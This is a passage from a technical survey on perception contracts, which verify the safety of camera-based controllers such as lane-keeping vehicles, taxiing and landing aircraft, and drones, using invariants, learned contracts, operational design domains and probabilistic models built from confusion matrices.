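It follows that the real system, with its camera and network, is safe. The proof shows by induction on the number of steps that every reachable real state has a partner in Inv. This holds at the start because initial states have initial partners, which are in Inv. Now suppose it holds for some reachable state. If the environment moves next, the model has a matching move, and Inv still holds because it is inductive. If the controller moves next, its estimate satisfies PC, so its command again leads to a state in Inv. The safety property depends only on the controller's own state and the variables that perception estimates. Partners agree on these, so a real state is safe if its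 partner is.

The invariant must be inductive. A set that only contains every state reachable under perfect perception is not enough, because perception errors can take the system to other states in the set, and the environment's next move might lead outside it from there. The proof does not use the assumption that the controller preserves Inv when its estimates are exact. That assumption is still a sensible starting point for the design, since a controller that fails with perfect information is unlikely to succeed with imperfect information.

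The assumption about the environment model does not involve machine learning, and it can fail however good the perception module is. Astorga and colleagues mention a model that lets the vehicle skid by any amount up to a limit, so they do not have to describe exactly how wet the road is. If a real vehicle skids beyond that limit, the theorem no longer applies.

Requiring conformance in every reachable state appears circular, because the reachable states depend on the estimates. Li and colleagues raise this problem about their own version of the theorem, which requires conformance on some set containing all the states the real system reaches. They answer that a very crude outer estimate of that set is enough to begin with, and that the contract can then be used to prove a much stronger requirement. Miao and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring conformance throughout R, so the induction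 doesn't depend on knowing in advance where the system will go.

Li and colleagues also define correctness differently. They ask only that every run in which the estimates come from M satisfies the requirement, rather than asking for a one-step invariant. One can check this condition with reachable sets. It suits an aircraft on its landing approach, where the safe region is a cone that narrows towards the runway.

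The theorem also helps diagnose failures. If a vehicle leaves the invariant and the environment model was adequate, an earlier estimate must have violated the contract. An engineer with a recording of the true states can look for that violation, which may come well before the vehicle crosses a lane marking.

### Leaving room for error near the target

A stricter invariant gives a stronger conclusion but tolerates less error. Suppose we want the vehicle in the example never to move further from the centre line, so that |d'| ≤ |d| at every step. For positive d, the permitted errors are then −d ≤ v ≤ 3d. This interval is the same as before at the edge, but it shrinks as the vehicle approaches the centre. At d = 0 the estimate must be exact, a requirement no real perception module can satisfy.

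Astorga and colleagues met the same problem. When their vehicle was slightly to the right of the centre line, a tiny error could place it on the left, and the controller would steer it further right. This violates the invariant but endangers nobody. They therefore relax the requirement to

V' ≤ max(V, ρ)

where V measures the distance from the desired state and ρ is a threshold. Below ρ the distance may grow again, though never past ρ. In the example, with V = |d| and ρ = 0.2, the permitted errors are as follows:

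| True offset (m) | Stay within 1 m | Never move further out | Relaxed, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to 3 | −1 to 3 | −1 to 3 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 to 2.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| 0.1 | −1.9 to 2.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 | −0.3 to 0.5 |
| 0 | −2 to 2 | 0 only | −0.4 to 0.4 |

With the relaxed invariant, the system tolerates any error of at most 0.2 metres everywhere, so here ρ is also the uniform error bound. The vehicle still cannot leave its lane, because V never exceeds the larger of ρ and its starting value.

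For the lane-tracking system, Astorga and colleagues define V as √(y² + θ²), with the distance in metres and the heading in radians. They divided the states into 40 regions and called a region safe if all of its training images preserved the invariant. Relaxation with ρ = 1 raised the number of safe regions from 22 to 30. A threshold of 1 is generous, since it allows a perfectly centred vehicle to drift almost a metre away.

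### Testing conformance

A contract refers to the ground truth, but the perception module receives only an image. Astorga and colleagues compare the ground truth to a ghost variable, which programmers add to a program for a proof and which the running program never uses. The proof can refer to the vehicle's true position at every step, although no component of the vehicle has access to it.

Conformance cannot be proved because nobody can define the set of images that the camera can take in a given state. Mitra and colleagues say that a perception contract is not an input-output contract for a network, so tools for verifying networks cannot check it. Astorga and colleagues mention that network verifiers could check a network against a contract, but that would require defining this set of images.

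Testing is straightforward by comparison. For each image with a known true state x, one checks whether the estimate x̂ lies in M(x). A simulator provides the true state, and extra sensors can measure it on a test track. A single estimate outside the contract refutes conformance, but passing tests can't prove that untested images conform.

Testing perception against the contract is also more useful than testing it for accuracy. An accuracy test penalizes every deviation from the truth. In the worked example, a contract test accepts an error of 2 metres at the centre but rejects an error of −1.1 metres at the edge. It also finds faults before they cause harm, because an estimate can violate the contract even when the vehicle happens to stay safe.

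Li and colleagues settle for measuring how often the module conforms. Let p be the probability that an estimate lies in the contract when one draws the state and the environment at random from a chosen distribution, and let p̂ be the fraction that does so in n independent samples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, with probability at least 1 − δ

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

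For a gap of 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this requires about 34,500 images. If the estimate for every image conforms, one can be 99.9 per cent confident that at least 99 per cent of all estimates do. The theorem applies only if every estimate conforms, and one cannot tell from the inequality whether any violations are scattered or concentrated at the edge of the lane.

The value of p also depends on how often the vehicle visits each state, as do the detector error rates discussed earlier. In addition, the inequality assumes the contract was chosen before seeing the samples. The learning algorithm of Li and colleagues fits the contract to the same samples it counts, so the bound needs fresh data to be strictly correct.

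A vehicle on the road cannot look up M(x), because it does not know x. It needs the reverse map, from an estimate to the true states or errors that could have produced it. Miao and colleagues use the preimage of a contract for this, and *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) presents a way to learn a map from each estimate to its likely error.

### Which specifications this covers

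The invariant form directly covers requirements written G p, where p is a condition on the current state. It covers many other safety properties if one adds memory to the state. For a rule such as "after entering a school zone, stay slow until leaving it", one adds a small automaton that tracks the rule and enters a bad state if the rule is violated. The specification then becomes "the automaton is never in its bad state", which is an invariant of the larger system. A deadline such as "reach the centre within ten steps" is also a safety property, and adding a counter to the state lets one handle it the same way. In these constructions, the automaton has to read the true propositions, not the estimated ones.

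The contract does not guarantee "eventually reach the centre", which sets no deadline. In the worked example, a perception module that always reports an offset of zero has error v = −d, which the contract permits for every d in R. The vehicle then never steers, so it stays in its lane forever without getting any closer to the centre. The relaxed invariant also permits this, since it only forbids V from growing.

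What liveness needs in addition is guaranteed progress. It is not enough for the vehicle to get closer at every step, because its offsets could shrink towards 0.5 metres and never pass it. A minimum amount of progress per step solves this. Suppose we require that whenever |d| > 0.3, the next offset be smaller by at least 0.1. For positive d, the permitted errors are then

0.2 − d ≤ v ≤ 3d − 0.2

which is −0.8 to 2.8 at the edge and narrows to −0.1 to 0.7 as d approaches 0.3. A vehicle that starts within 1 metre of the centre line comes within 0.3 metres after at most seven steps. The module that always reports zero now fails, as it should.

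One can also use both contracts together. The wide one must hold in every frame, since a single violation may take the vehicle out of its lane. The narrow one can fail occasionally, because any seven consecutive frames that satisfy it bring the vehicle close to the centre. Liveness then rests partly on the assumption that such a run of frames eventually occurs. A contract that relates one true state to one estimate cannot express this assumption. Astorga and colleagues leave contracts over sequences of frames, and temporal properties beyond safety, to future work.

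### Starting without a network

Some researchers start with the controller alone and work out what it needs from perception. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) compute the weakest assumption about perception under which the rest of a system is safe. This assumption rules out only sequences of perception outputs that could lead to a violation. Their example is an aeroplane that follows the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet uses camera images to estimate the aeroplane's distance from the line and its heading. The aeroplane must stay within 8 metres of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

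They model the controller and the aeroplane as a labelled transition system, a graph whose arrows carry labels for estimates, commands and true states. The coarsest model has three positions (left, centre and right) and three headings (straight, turned left and turned right), so there are nine possible estimates. The controller has three commands: go straight, turn left and turn right. Păsăreanu and colleagues first check that the model is safe if every estimate is correct. They then let the estimates be arbitrarily wrong and run the following algorithm:

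1. Combine the model with the safety property in such a way that every violation leads to an error state. Hide all labels except those that the assumption may mention.
2. Work backwards from the error state. If a state can reach it by a hidden step or an update of the true state, which perception has no power to prevent, count that state as an error too.
3. Make the graph deterministic by merging states that the same sequence of labels can reach. If a merged group includes the error state, count the whole group as an error.
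4. Add a sink state for label sequences that the model can never produce, so that the assumption places no restriction on them.
5. Remove the error state and all arrows that lead to it.

The remaining graph is the assumption. When it may mention both estimates and true states, Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that the perception side satisfies it if and only if the complete system is safe. For the coarse taxiing model, one can read off which estimates are safe in each true state:

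| True state of the aeroplane | Commands that cause a violation | Safe estimates, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | none | 9 |
| Centre, turned left | left | 6 |
| Centre, turned right | right | 6 |
| Left, straight | left | 6 |
| Left, turned left | left, straight | 3 |
| Right, straight | right | 6 |
| Right, turned right | right, straight | 3 |

The other two combinations never occur in the model. The counts are multiples of three because the controller issues each command for exactly three of the nine estimates. This is in effect the largest correct contract M* for a finite system. As in the lane example, it gives perception complete freedom in the middle and little at the edges.

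Suppose the aeroplane is in the centre and pointing straight, and the network wrongly reports that it is on the left, which the assumption permits. The controller turns right, and the aeroplane ends up on the right, pointing right. Now only the three estimates that produce a left turn are safe, and a report of "centre, straight" would send the aeroplane off the taxiway.

Păsăreanu and colleagues turn such entries into local specifications for testing and training, each listing the acceptable outputs for an image with a known true state. Mitra and colleagues note the similarity to perception contracts. The main difference is that Păsăreanu and colleagues' assumption does not depend on any data from the network. It therefore applies to any network that might be installed, but does not establish whether TaxiNet or any other network satisfies it.

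For use at run time, Păsăreanu and colleagues compute a second assumption that mentions only estimates. It has seven states, and its transitions match the seven rows of the table. The monitor tracks the aeroplane by dead reckoning, without access to the true state. This is possible because the starting position is known, each estimate determines a command, and each command determines the next position in the model. If wind or a slippery surface moves the real aeroplane differently, the monitor will be in the wrong row and its guarantee will no longer hold. Hiding the true states can only make an assumption stricter, and for some systems it leaves no sequence of estimates that is certain to be safe.

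With three positions, the model of the controller and aeroplane has 99 states, and the computation takes less than a tenth of a second. With 101 positions, the model has 92,709 states, the assumption has 301, and the computation takes 82 seconds on a laptop.

Păsăreanu and colleagues then added the monitor to a probabilistic model of TaxiNet's errors, based on 11,108 images, and a model checker confirmed that the aeroplane never violated either limit. This is a good check of the construction, but it relies on the same models of the controller and the dynamics. The monitor aborts the run when an estimate violates the assumption. The probability of an abort approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. The aeroplane is safe in the model because the run stops, and the model does not cover what a real aeroplane should do after an abort.

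### Precursors

The idea of judging perception errors by their effect on the whole system predates the term "perception contract". In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) use it to look for failures in an emergency braking system that should keep a car more than 5 metres from any obstacle. Searching every image the camera might produce is infeasible, because there are 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels.

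They therefore begin without images. A first program simulates the car with two imaginary classifiers, one always right and one always wrong. The cases where the choice of classifier can affect the outcome form a region of uncertainty. A second program samples images only from this region and looks for misclassifications. The first program then checks whether any of these leads to a collision. If none does, it updates the region, and the search continues until it finds a collision or runs out of time.

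Outside the region of uncertainty, perception errors seem not to matter, much as in a state where M(x) contains every possible estimate. The comparison is inexact because the two imaginary classifiers cover only two of the 2ⁿ possible patterns of right and wrong answers over n frames. A car might be safe with both classifiers and still crash with a detector that switches between right and wrong answers. The correctness condition covers all such mixtures, because it allows the system to receive any estimate in M(x) at every step.

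*Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (Ghosh, Pant and colleagues, 2019) came closer to the later definition. Its simplified perception model maps each state to a set of possible estimates, as M does, but the paper uses the model to redesign the controller. One program chooses parameters that make the controller safe with the current perception model. Another searches a detailed simulator for runs in which that controller fails. The data from these runs are then used to improve the perception model, and the cycle repeats.

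Ghosh, Ravanbakhsh and Seshia, in a poster with the same title, give results for two simulated vehicles. The first keeps its lane. A conventional vision program, without a neural network, estimates its offset from the centre line poorly, while a compass and GPS measure its heading accurately. After five rounds the search found no more failures. The steering gain on the heading had grown from 0.5 to 3.93 in size, while the gain on the offset had fallen from 0.8 to 0.63, so the controller relied more on the heading, the more accurate measurement. The second vehicle brakes for traffic cones that a neural network detects. In the second round it failed only when a nearby broken-down car was similar in colour to the cones, and in the third the search found no failures.

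The search stops after a fixed number of attempts, so finding no failure does not prove safety. Ghosh and colleagues also do not claim that their perception model contains all the errors the real module can make.

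## Building a contract from data and finding the conditions where it holds

Building a contract requires labelled images, which provide evidence of the network's errors, and the controller's code and equations of motion, which determine which errors are tolerable. In 2021, Hsieh and colleagues set three aims for a model that combines this information: the system should be provably safe when the model replaces the perception module, engineers should be able to understand the model, and the model should be close to the module's actual behaviour.

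### A centre from the images, a radius from the controller

The fuller version of their method dates from 2022. Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, divide the states into cells and permit a ball of estimates in each:

M(x) = {x̂ : ‖x̂ − (A·x + b)‖ ≤ r}

For the lane-tracking vehicle, x and x̂ are the true and estimated values of its distance from the centre line and its heading. The construction has four steps for each cell:

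1. Run the perception module on images from states in the cell, and record each estimate with its ground truth.
2. Fit the matrix A and the vector b by linear regression, so that A·x + b is the module's typical estimate in state x.
3. With an optimization solver, find the smallest distance between A·x + b and an unsafe estimate, over all states in the cell. An estimate is unsafe if the controller's response to it would violate the invariant.
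4. Set r slightly below that distance, to allow for the solver's own error. If there are no unsafe estimates, r is infinite.

The images determine only the centre of the ball. The controller and the dynamics determine its radius, so correctness holds by construction. How many of the module's estimates fall inside the ball remains an open question.

The one-dimensional vehicle removes half of its estimated offset d̂ in each step and has to stay within 1 metre of the centre line, so at a true offset d its safe estimates run from 2d − 2 to 2d + 2. Suppose regression over the cell from d = 0.5 to d = 1 gives a typical estimate of 0.8d + 0.1. The nearest unsafe estimate is 2.1 − 1.2d away. This distance is smallest at d = 1, so the ball's radius r is 0.9. Splitting the cell at d = 0.75 raises the radius to 1.2 in the inner half and leaves it at 0.9 in the outer half, so smaller cells can allow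 larger balls. A ball also excludes some safe estimates. At d = 1, the ball of radius 0.9 covers estimates from 0 to 1.8, although anything from 0 to 4 would be safe.

Because the solver works with formulas but the vehicle runs code, Hsieh and colleagues inserted the finished contract into a C program of the controller and the dynamics and confirmed the invariant with CBMC, a verifier for C programs. This check covers small differences between the formula and the program, such as the code's use of a library arctangent function to avoid dividing by zero.

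They applied the method to the lane-tracking vehicle at distances of up to 1.2 metres and headings of up to 15 degrees, with images of two-, four- and six-lane roads by day and at dawn. A contract with 160 cells took about 18 minutes, or 7 seconds per cell. They measured conformance as the share of test estimates inside the ball, using at least 300 images per cell. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true share is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured one, with 90 per cent confidence. This confidence applies to each cell separately, so on average up to 16 of the 160 bounds could be wrong.

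In several cells of the finest grid, more than 90 per cent of the estimates were inside the ball, and conformance improved when the test images showed only two-lane roads. Conformance was close to zero around the middle of the lane, where the vehicle is safest. This is because the strict invariant never allows V, the combined error in position and heading, to grow, which leaves room for almost no estimation error near the target. If the typical estimate there is slightly biased, the contract can be empty.

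When Hsieh and colleagues required only that V stay below 1.27, the gap in the middle disappeared. Two corners of the grid, which contain the truly unsafe states, still had low conformance. Low conformance looks the same on a map whether the network or the invariant causes it, so an engineer who finds a bad cell has to work out which one is the cause.

The ball also gives a heading error of one radian the same weight as a position error of one metre. A radius of 0.2 permits a position error of 20 centimetres or a heading error of 11 degrees, whether or not these are equally dangerous. Rescaling the coordinates helps, but the ball remains symmetric about its centre, so it cannot match the shape of a safe set that extends much further on one side.

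### A learner proposes and a solver checks

Astorga and colleagues wanted contracts that contain every safe estimate in the training data. Their tool, Perceptor, searches for one in each region of the state space as follows:

1. Collect the training pairs of ground truth and estimate that preserve the invariant, and label them positive.
2. Build a decision tree that separates the positive pairs from any negative ones without a single mistake.
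3. With the solver Gurobi, look for a pair that the tree permits but that would let the controller violate the invariant.
4. If there is such a pair, label it negative and return to step 2. If there is none, the tree is the contract.

Each counterexample forces the next tree to exclude more values. The tree's tests compare sums and differences of variables with constants, so the permitted set can have several parts and need not be symmetric. Astorga and colleagues tried trees that use only the errors in distance and heading, and trees that use the true and estimated values of both.

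They print one contract, for a vehicle between 0.6 and 1.2 metres left of the centre line and pointing 6 to 9 degrees back towards it. Let s = (y − ŷ) + (θ − θ̂), the sum of the two errors, which is positive when the estimates are on the whole too far to the right. The contract is then:

- If s is below 0.163, the estimate is permitted when θ − θ̂ is below 0.132.
- If s is between 0.163 and 0.415, it is permitted when y + θ + θ̂ is at least 0.859.
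- If s is 0.415 or more, it is never permitted.

Exact estimates satisfy the contract because s and θ − θ̂ are then zero. The contract restricts errors that place the vehicle too far to the right, which are dangerous, but not errors to the left, which only make the controller steer harder towards the centre. The direction of the rule is easy to understand in hindsight, but the condition with 0.859 has no obvious physical meaning. Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write such contracts by hand.

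The proof of correctness has a gap. Gurobi approximates trigonometric functions and works with rounded numbers, so it sometimes returns a pair that the tree already excludes. For example, it might return a heading error of exactly 0.132 when the contract requires one below 0.132. Labelling such a pair negative achieves nothing. Perceptor uses a second solver, Z3, to detect these spurious counterexamples. If Gurobi returns only spurious counterexamples, Perceptor accepts the contract.

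Astorga and colleagues acknowledge that they have not technically proved such a contract safe, because Gurobi may have missed a genuine counterexample. Without that proof, one premise of the theorem about perception contracts remains unestablished, even if every estimate conforms to the contract. Hsieh and colleagues guard better against solver error in their approximate abstractions by subtracting the solver's error bound from the radius and checking the result again with CBMC.

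### Where Perceptor found contracts

For the lane-tracking vehicle, Astorga and colleagues used 24,144 pairs of ground truth and estimate, again from three types of road by day and at dawn. They ran Perceptor on each of the 40 regions, including the "unsafe" ones, where at least one training image leads to a violation. They did this with both the strict invariant and the relaxed one, which has a threshold of 1.

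| Invariant and speed | Tree uses | Contracts in safe regions | Mean time | Contracts in unsafe regions | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, 2.8 m/s | two errors | 18 of 22 | 577 s | 13 of 18 | 378 s |
| Strict, 2.8 m/s | four values | 19 of 22 | 1,035 s | 12 of 18 | 962 s |
| Relaxed, 2.8 m/s | two errors | 30 of 30 | 72 s | 8 of 10 | 175 s |
| Relaxed, 2.8 m/s | four values | 26 of 30 | 97 s | 7 of 10 | 100 s |
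| Relaxed, 2.5 to 3.0 m/s | two errors | 28 of 30 | 252 s | 8 of 10 | 664 s |
| Relaxed, 2.5 to 3.0 m/s | four values | 30 of 30 | 321 s | 10 of 10 | 872 s |

Over all six experiments, Perceptor found a contract in 209 of 240 attempts. Relaxing the invariant helped most, since it made more regions safe and reduced the time per region. Using all four values had mixed effects. At constant speed and with the relaxed invariant, it led to fewer contracts than the two errors alone, although anything one can express through the errors can presumably also be written with the four values. If so, the failures were due to the search and not to a lack of expressive power. (The text of the paper claims success in all 30 safe regions for that experiment too, but the results table gives 26, and a later comparison in the paper agrees with the table.)

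A contract for an unsafe region contains only the safe training estimates, so the network has already violated it, and the contract cannot support a proof that the existing system is safe. It can still be used as a target for retraining the network or as a test for new images.

The second system was a robot that drives between rows of crops 76 centimetres apart, using a different network and different equations of motion. It must not touch the plants, and it must not turn more than 30 degrees away from the row because its network fails when the camera faces the crops. From 7,733 pairs, covering several fields and stages of growth, Perceptor found contracts in all 14 safe regions within about 5 seconds each on average. In the 11 unsafe regions, trees over the two errors succeeded in only four. Trees over all four values succeeded in all 11 but took over 18 minutes per region. The richer language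 therefore helped, at least where the network makes both safe and unsafe errors.

Astorga and colleagues then tested the contracts on new images from closed-loop simulations, using 800 runs of 20 seconds with the vehicle and 400 runs of 10 seconds with the robot. They counted a pair as correctly classified if the contract accepted a safe estimate or rejected an unsafe one. With the relaxed invariant, the vehicle's contracts classified 99.9 per cent of pairs correctly in safe regions. In unsafe regions, they classified 80 per cent correctly with trees over the errors and 89 per cent with trees over all four values. The robot's contracts classified all pairs correctly in safe regions, and 83 and 99.5 per cent in unsafe ones.

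With the strict invariant, most results for the vehicle were between 90 and 92 per cent, but trees over all four values scored only 54 per cent in unsafe regions. A correct contract never accepts an unsafe estimate, so these mistakes should all be rejections of safe estimates. A monitor based on such a contract would raise many false alarms.

### Simple and expressive contracts compared

Astorga and colleagues also ran Hsieh and colleagues' method on the lane-tracking vehicle, at constant speed and with the relaxed invariant. The test images in this comparison came from uniformly sampled positions and headings rather than from closed-loop runs.

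| | Tree, two errors | Tree, four values | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions with a contract | 38 of 40 | 33 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Mean time per region | 94 s | 98 s | 5 s |
| Safe training estimates included, safe regions | 100% | 99.98% | 94.7% |
| The same in the worst safe region | 100% | 99.6% | 64.2% |
| Safe training estimates included, unsafe regions | 100% | 100% | 50.9% |
| Test pairs classified correctly, safe regions | 99.9% | 99.9% | 96.4% |
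| Test pairs classified correctly, unsafe regions | 96.4% | 96.6% | 56.8% |

The trees cover far more of the network's safe behaviour. The theorem requires every estimate to conform, so a safe module fails to conform if the ball omits even 5 per cent of its safe estimates. The comparison somewhat favours the trees, because Perceptor either includes all the safe training pairs or fails, and the percentages and mean times appear to leave out the regions where it failed. The ball method always returns a contract, but in at least one region that contract contained none of the safe estimates.

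Balls are quicker to compute and easier to read. From A, b and r, an engineer can see that the network places the vehicle, for example, 20 centimetres too far left in some part of the lane, and how far the estimates may scatter around that value. A decision tree is harder to interpret, but it can show that errors in one direction are harmless, which a ball cannot. Most of Perceptor's trees were small, with two to four branches on average. For verifying a fixed system in a few dimensions, the extra minute or two per region seems worthwhile. The later algorithms for aircraft and drones use balls again, with a centre and radius that vary with the state. They have to rebuild the contract many times, so a simple shape helps.

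### Removing the conditions that cause failures

In ten of the 40 lane regions, no correct contract can contain all of LaneNet's estimates, because some of the training estimates are unsafe. An engineer can respond by improving the network, changing the controller or limiting the conditions of use. Li and colleagues' DaRePC algorithm automates the last option. It looks for an operational design domain, a range of environmental conditions in which the system works safely, and builds a contract for that range.

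To learn a contract, DaRePC samples states and environments and fits the typical estimate by regression, as Hsieh and colleagues did. It obtains the radius differently, by quantile regression, which fits a curve that a chosen share of the errors lies below. The user thus fixes the level of conformance in advance, and correctness is the condition that may fail. The algorithm then works as follows:

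1. Learn a contract for the current set of environments.
2. Take a set of initial states and compute the reachable set of a system that may receive any estimate the contract permits.
3. If the reachable set stays inside the required region at all times, these initial states are done.
4. If at some time it lies entirely outside the required region, return the initial states and environments as a counterexample.
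5. If it lies partly outside, split the initial states into two sets, remove some environments and start again with a new contract.

The algorithm removes environments where the estimates are far from the truth. It always keeps a nominal environment, chosen because the system works there from at least one initial state. Li and colleagues prove that the algorithm ends with either a contract or a counterexample if the contracts conform and shrink to the module's actual output as the environments shrink to the nominal one. The system must also satisfy or violate the requirement with some margin, because otherwise the splitting could continue forever.

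The published version of DaRePC does not recheck initial states that have passed, even though the contract changes later. This is harmless if each new contract lies inside the previous one. Li and colleagues observed this nesting when they compared contracts after zero, three and six rounds of removing environments, but an algorithm that relies on it should check it every time the contract changes.

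### Safe and unsafe light for landing

Li and colleagues applied DaRePC to a simulated aircraft that lands using a camera. The planned approach starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point at a height of 120 metres and follows a 3-degree slope at a constant 10 metres per second. A network finds key points on the runway, and a geometric algorithm computes the aircraft's position and orientation from them. The aircraft must stay within a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway, or break off the landing.

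They varied the ambient light from 0.2 to 1.2 on the simulator's scale and the angle of the sun from −0.1 to 0.6 radians. The nominal environment had an ambient light of 1.0 and a sun angle of 0. After 12 rounds, DaRePC had found a safe set of conditions with an irregular shape:

| Ambient light | Sun angle (radians) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 or above 1.15 | various | many conditions removed |
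| 0.95 to 1.1 | 0.25 to 0.4 | removed, because glare hides the key points |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.25 to 0.4 | kept, because the sun makes up for the low ambient light |

Separate permitted ranges for each factor cannot describe this set. Any pair of ranges that includes the nominal conditions and the dim but sunlit ones also includes an ambient light of 1.0 with the sun at 0.3 radians, where glare makes the estimates unreliable. A specification that listed only minimum and maximum values would therefore exclude some safe conditions or include some dangerous ones.

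The final contract contained 92.4 per cent of the sampled estimates, against a target of 90 per cent. In 30 simulated landings under the permitted conditions, the aircraft met the requirement every time, and 98.6 per cent of about 30,000 estimates lay within the contract. The other 410 estimates, nearly 14 per landing on average, fell outside it. The theorem's premise therefore did not hold in these simulations, so the proof does not establish that the landings were safe. In one landing, the aircraft left the computed reachable set but stayed within the required region.

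The 30 successful landings are separate evidence, but they are too few to show high reliability. With no failures in 30 landings, the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Results were clearly worse in the removed conditions, where eight out of ten landings violated the requirement. For a different set of initial positions, DaRePC returned a counterexample after splitting the initial states five times and shrinking the environments eight times. All 30 simulations from that counterexample violated the requirement.

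The other test used a drone flying through a series of gates in simulated fog and varying light. Its perception module is a particle filter, which combines the current image with earlier ones. Li and colleagues set the conformance target at only 70 per cent because this module is so sensitive. After 23 rounds, the safe conditions formed a roughly ball-shaped region around clear air and bright light. The drone completed all 20 test flights inside that region and violated the requirement in 19 of 20 flights outside it.

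A contract that maps one true state to a set of estimates does not fit a particle filter well, because the filter's estimate also depends on how the drone reached that state. Li and colleagues dealt with this by sampling along the planned path. The 93.6 per cent conformance measured in the test flights therefore applies to flights close to that path, and a different route through the same gates would need new data.

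### Contracts that guarantee convergence

DaRePC checks that an aircraft stays inside the required region from a given set of initial states. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) adds a guarantee that the aircraft approaches its target. It uses a Lyapunov function V of the state, which is large far from the target and decreases as the system moves. The earlier requirement was only that V not increase.

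Let F(x, x̂) be the velocity of the state when the true state is x and the controller acts on the estimate x̂. As before, M(x) must contain the module's estimate in every permitted environment. The correctness condition is now

∇V(x) · F(x, x̂) ≤ −W(x) for every x and every x̂ in M(x)

The left-hand side is the rate at which V changes. W is zero inside the target set and positive outside it, so V decreases outside the target whichever permitted estimate the controller receives. The distance to the target set therefore tends to zero if all estimates conform. Li and colleagues say these contracts strictly generalize those based on invariants.

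Perception error limits how small the target set can be. Suppose a vehicle's offset d changes at the rate −d̂, the estimate d̂ is off by at most m, and V = d²/2. Then V changes at the rate −d·d̂, which is at most −|d|(|d| − m). With m = 0.2 metres, V decreases by at least 0.03 per second wherever |d| is above 0.3, so the vehicle approaches a target set of that size. If fog raises m to 0.5, V is no longer guaranteed to decrease when |d| is between 0.3 and 0.5 metres. The analysis must then either use a larger target set or exclude foggy conditions.

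The 2025 algorithm, DaReLPC, excludes the fog. It learns a contract as DaRePC does and divides the states into a fine grid. For each cell, it uses CROWN, a neural-network verification tool, to compute an upper bound on the rate of change of V. If the bound is negative in every cell outside the target, the contract is correct. Otherwise, the algorithm removes some environments and learns a new contract. It does not need to follow the system over time or split initial states, but someone has to supply a suitable V. Li and colleagues start from the controller's Lyapunov function for exact estimates.

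They call the algorithm sound because it outputs a Lyapunov perception contract. But their definition requires every estimate to conform, and the learning step ensures only that a chosen share of them does, with high confidence. The CROWN check therefore establishes the correctness condition, while conformance has only a statistical guarantee, as in DaRePC.

Li and colleagues tested the method on a simplified model of the landing aircraft. The target set is V ≤ 6.48, which limits the position error to 3.6 metres, since 3.6²/2 = 6.48. Outside it they set W to 0.001, so V is certain to fall by only 0.23 during the 230-second approach. That rate is far too slow for a landing, because an aircraft with the correct heading is certain to reach the target before touchdown only if its initial error is below about 3.66 metres. The aircraft may converge much faster in practice, but a proof for a real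 landing would need a larger W or an explicit deadline.

In their 2025 work, Li and colleagues used both the earlier simulator and Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, the latter with ambient light between 0.6 and 1 and a snow level between 0 and 0.4. They found contracts and matching sets of safe conditions for both kinds of images. The experimenters still control snow and light, so they can remove a condition and measure the effect. Neither algorithm can exclude a condition that nobody varied, such as a dirty lens or worn runway markings, and a change in such a condition can invalidate the contract after deployment.

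An operational design domain also helps only if someone can tell whether the aircraft is inside it. The sun's angle is easy to calculate, but the amount of glare reaching the camera is not. Some researchers therefore also use contracts during operation. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* is one example, and Miao and colleagues (2026) use contracts to correct estimates.

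## Probabilistic models of perception built from error rates

In the landing tests just described, some estimates fell outside the contract, so the theorem about contracts did not apply. A probabilistic model includes such errors and how often they occur, so one can calculate how often they lead to a violation. The only information required from the network is a table of its error rates, which most developers compute anyway.

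### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

This table is the confusion matrix. Its entry C(x̂ | x) is the share of test images with true value x for which the perception module reports x̂. For a detector that reports either "pedestrian" or "clear", it might look like this:

| Ground truth | Reports "pedestrian" | Reports "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Clear | 0.05 | 0.95 |

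The controller g turns each estimate into a command, and the dynamics f turn the command into the next state. The probability of moving from state x to state x' is therefore

P(x, x') = the sum of C(x̂ | x) over all x̂ with f(x, g(x̂)) = x'

These probabilities define a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and on chance. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) gives a short algorithm for constructing the chain. For every state and every possible estimate, the algorithm works out where the system would go next and adds the estimate's probability to that transition.

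Suppose a car gets three looks at a pedestrian before it is too late to brake, misses the pedestrian with probability 0.1 at each look, and stops at the first detection. The chain has one state for each look, one for "stopped" and one for "failed". Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of ending in "failed" from the first, second and third look. A probabilistic model checker, such as PRISM or Storm, finds them by solving one equation per state:

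p₃ = 0.1

p₂ = 0.1 · p₃

p₁ = 0.1 · p₂

The formula F *failed* therefore has probability 0.001, and G ¬*failed* has probability 0.999. For a more complicated formula, the tool combines the chain with an automaton that tracks the formula, then solves equations of the same kind.

The result of 0.001 assumes that the three misses are independent. If one cause, such as dark clothing at night, produces either all three misses or none, the car fails with probability 0.1. The confusion matrix and the per-frame accuracy are the same in both cases. Badithela and colleagues prove that their chain gives the correct probability for a formula, but their proof assumes independence because they define the probability of a run as the product of its step probabilities.

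### Which errors to count

Badithela and colleagues analysed an example in which a car drives along a road of 65 cells. The car must stop just before a stretch of pavement if a pedestrian is there, but not otherwise. Its speed changes by at most one unit per step. The classifier recognizes a pedestrian with probability 10/15, mistakes the pedestrian for another object with probability 2/15, and reports an empty pavement with probability 3/15. The car slows to a crawl if the classifier reports an object and speeds up if it reports an empty pavement.

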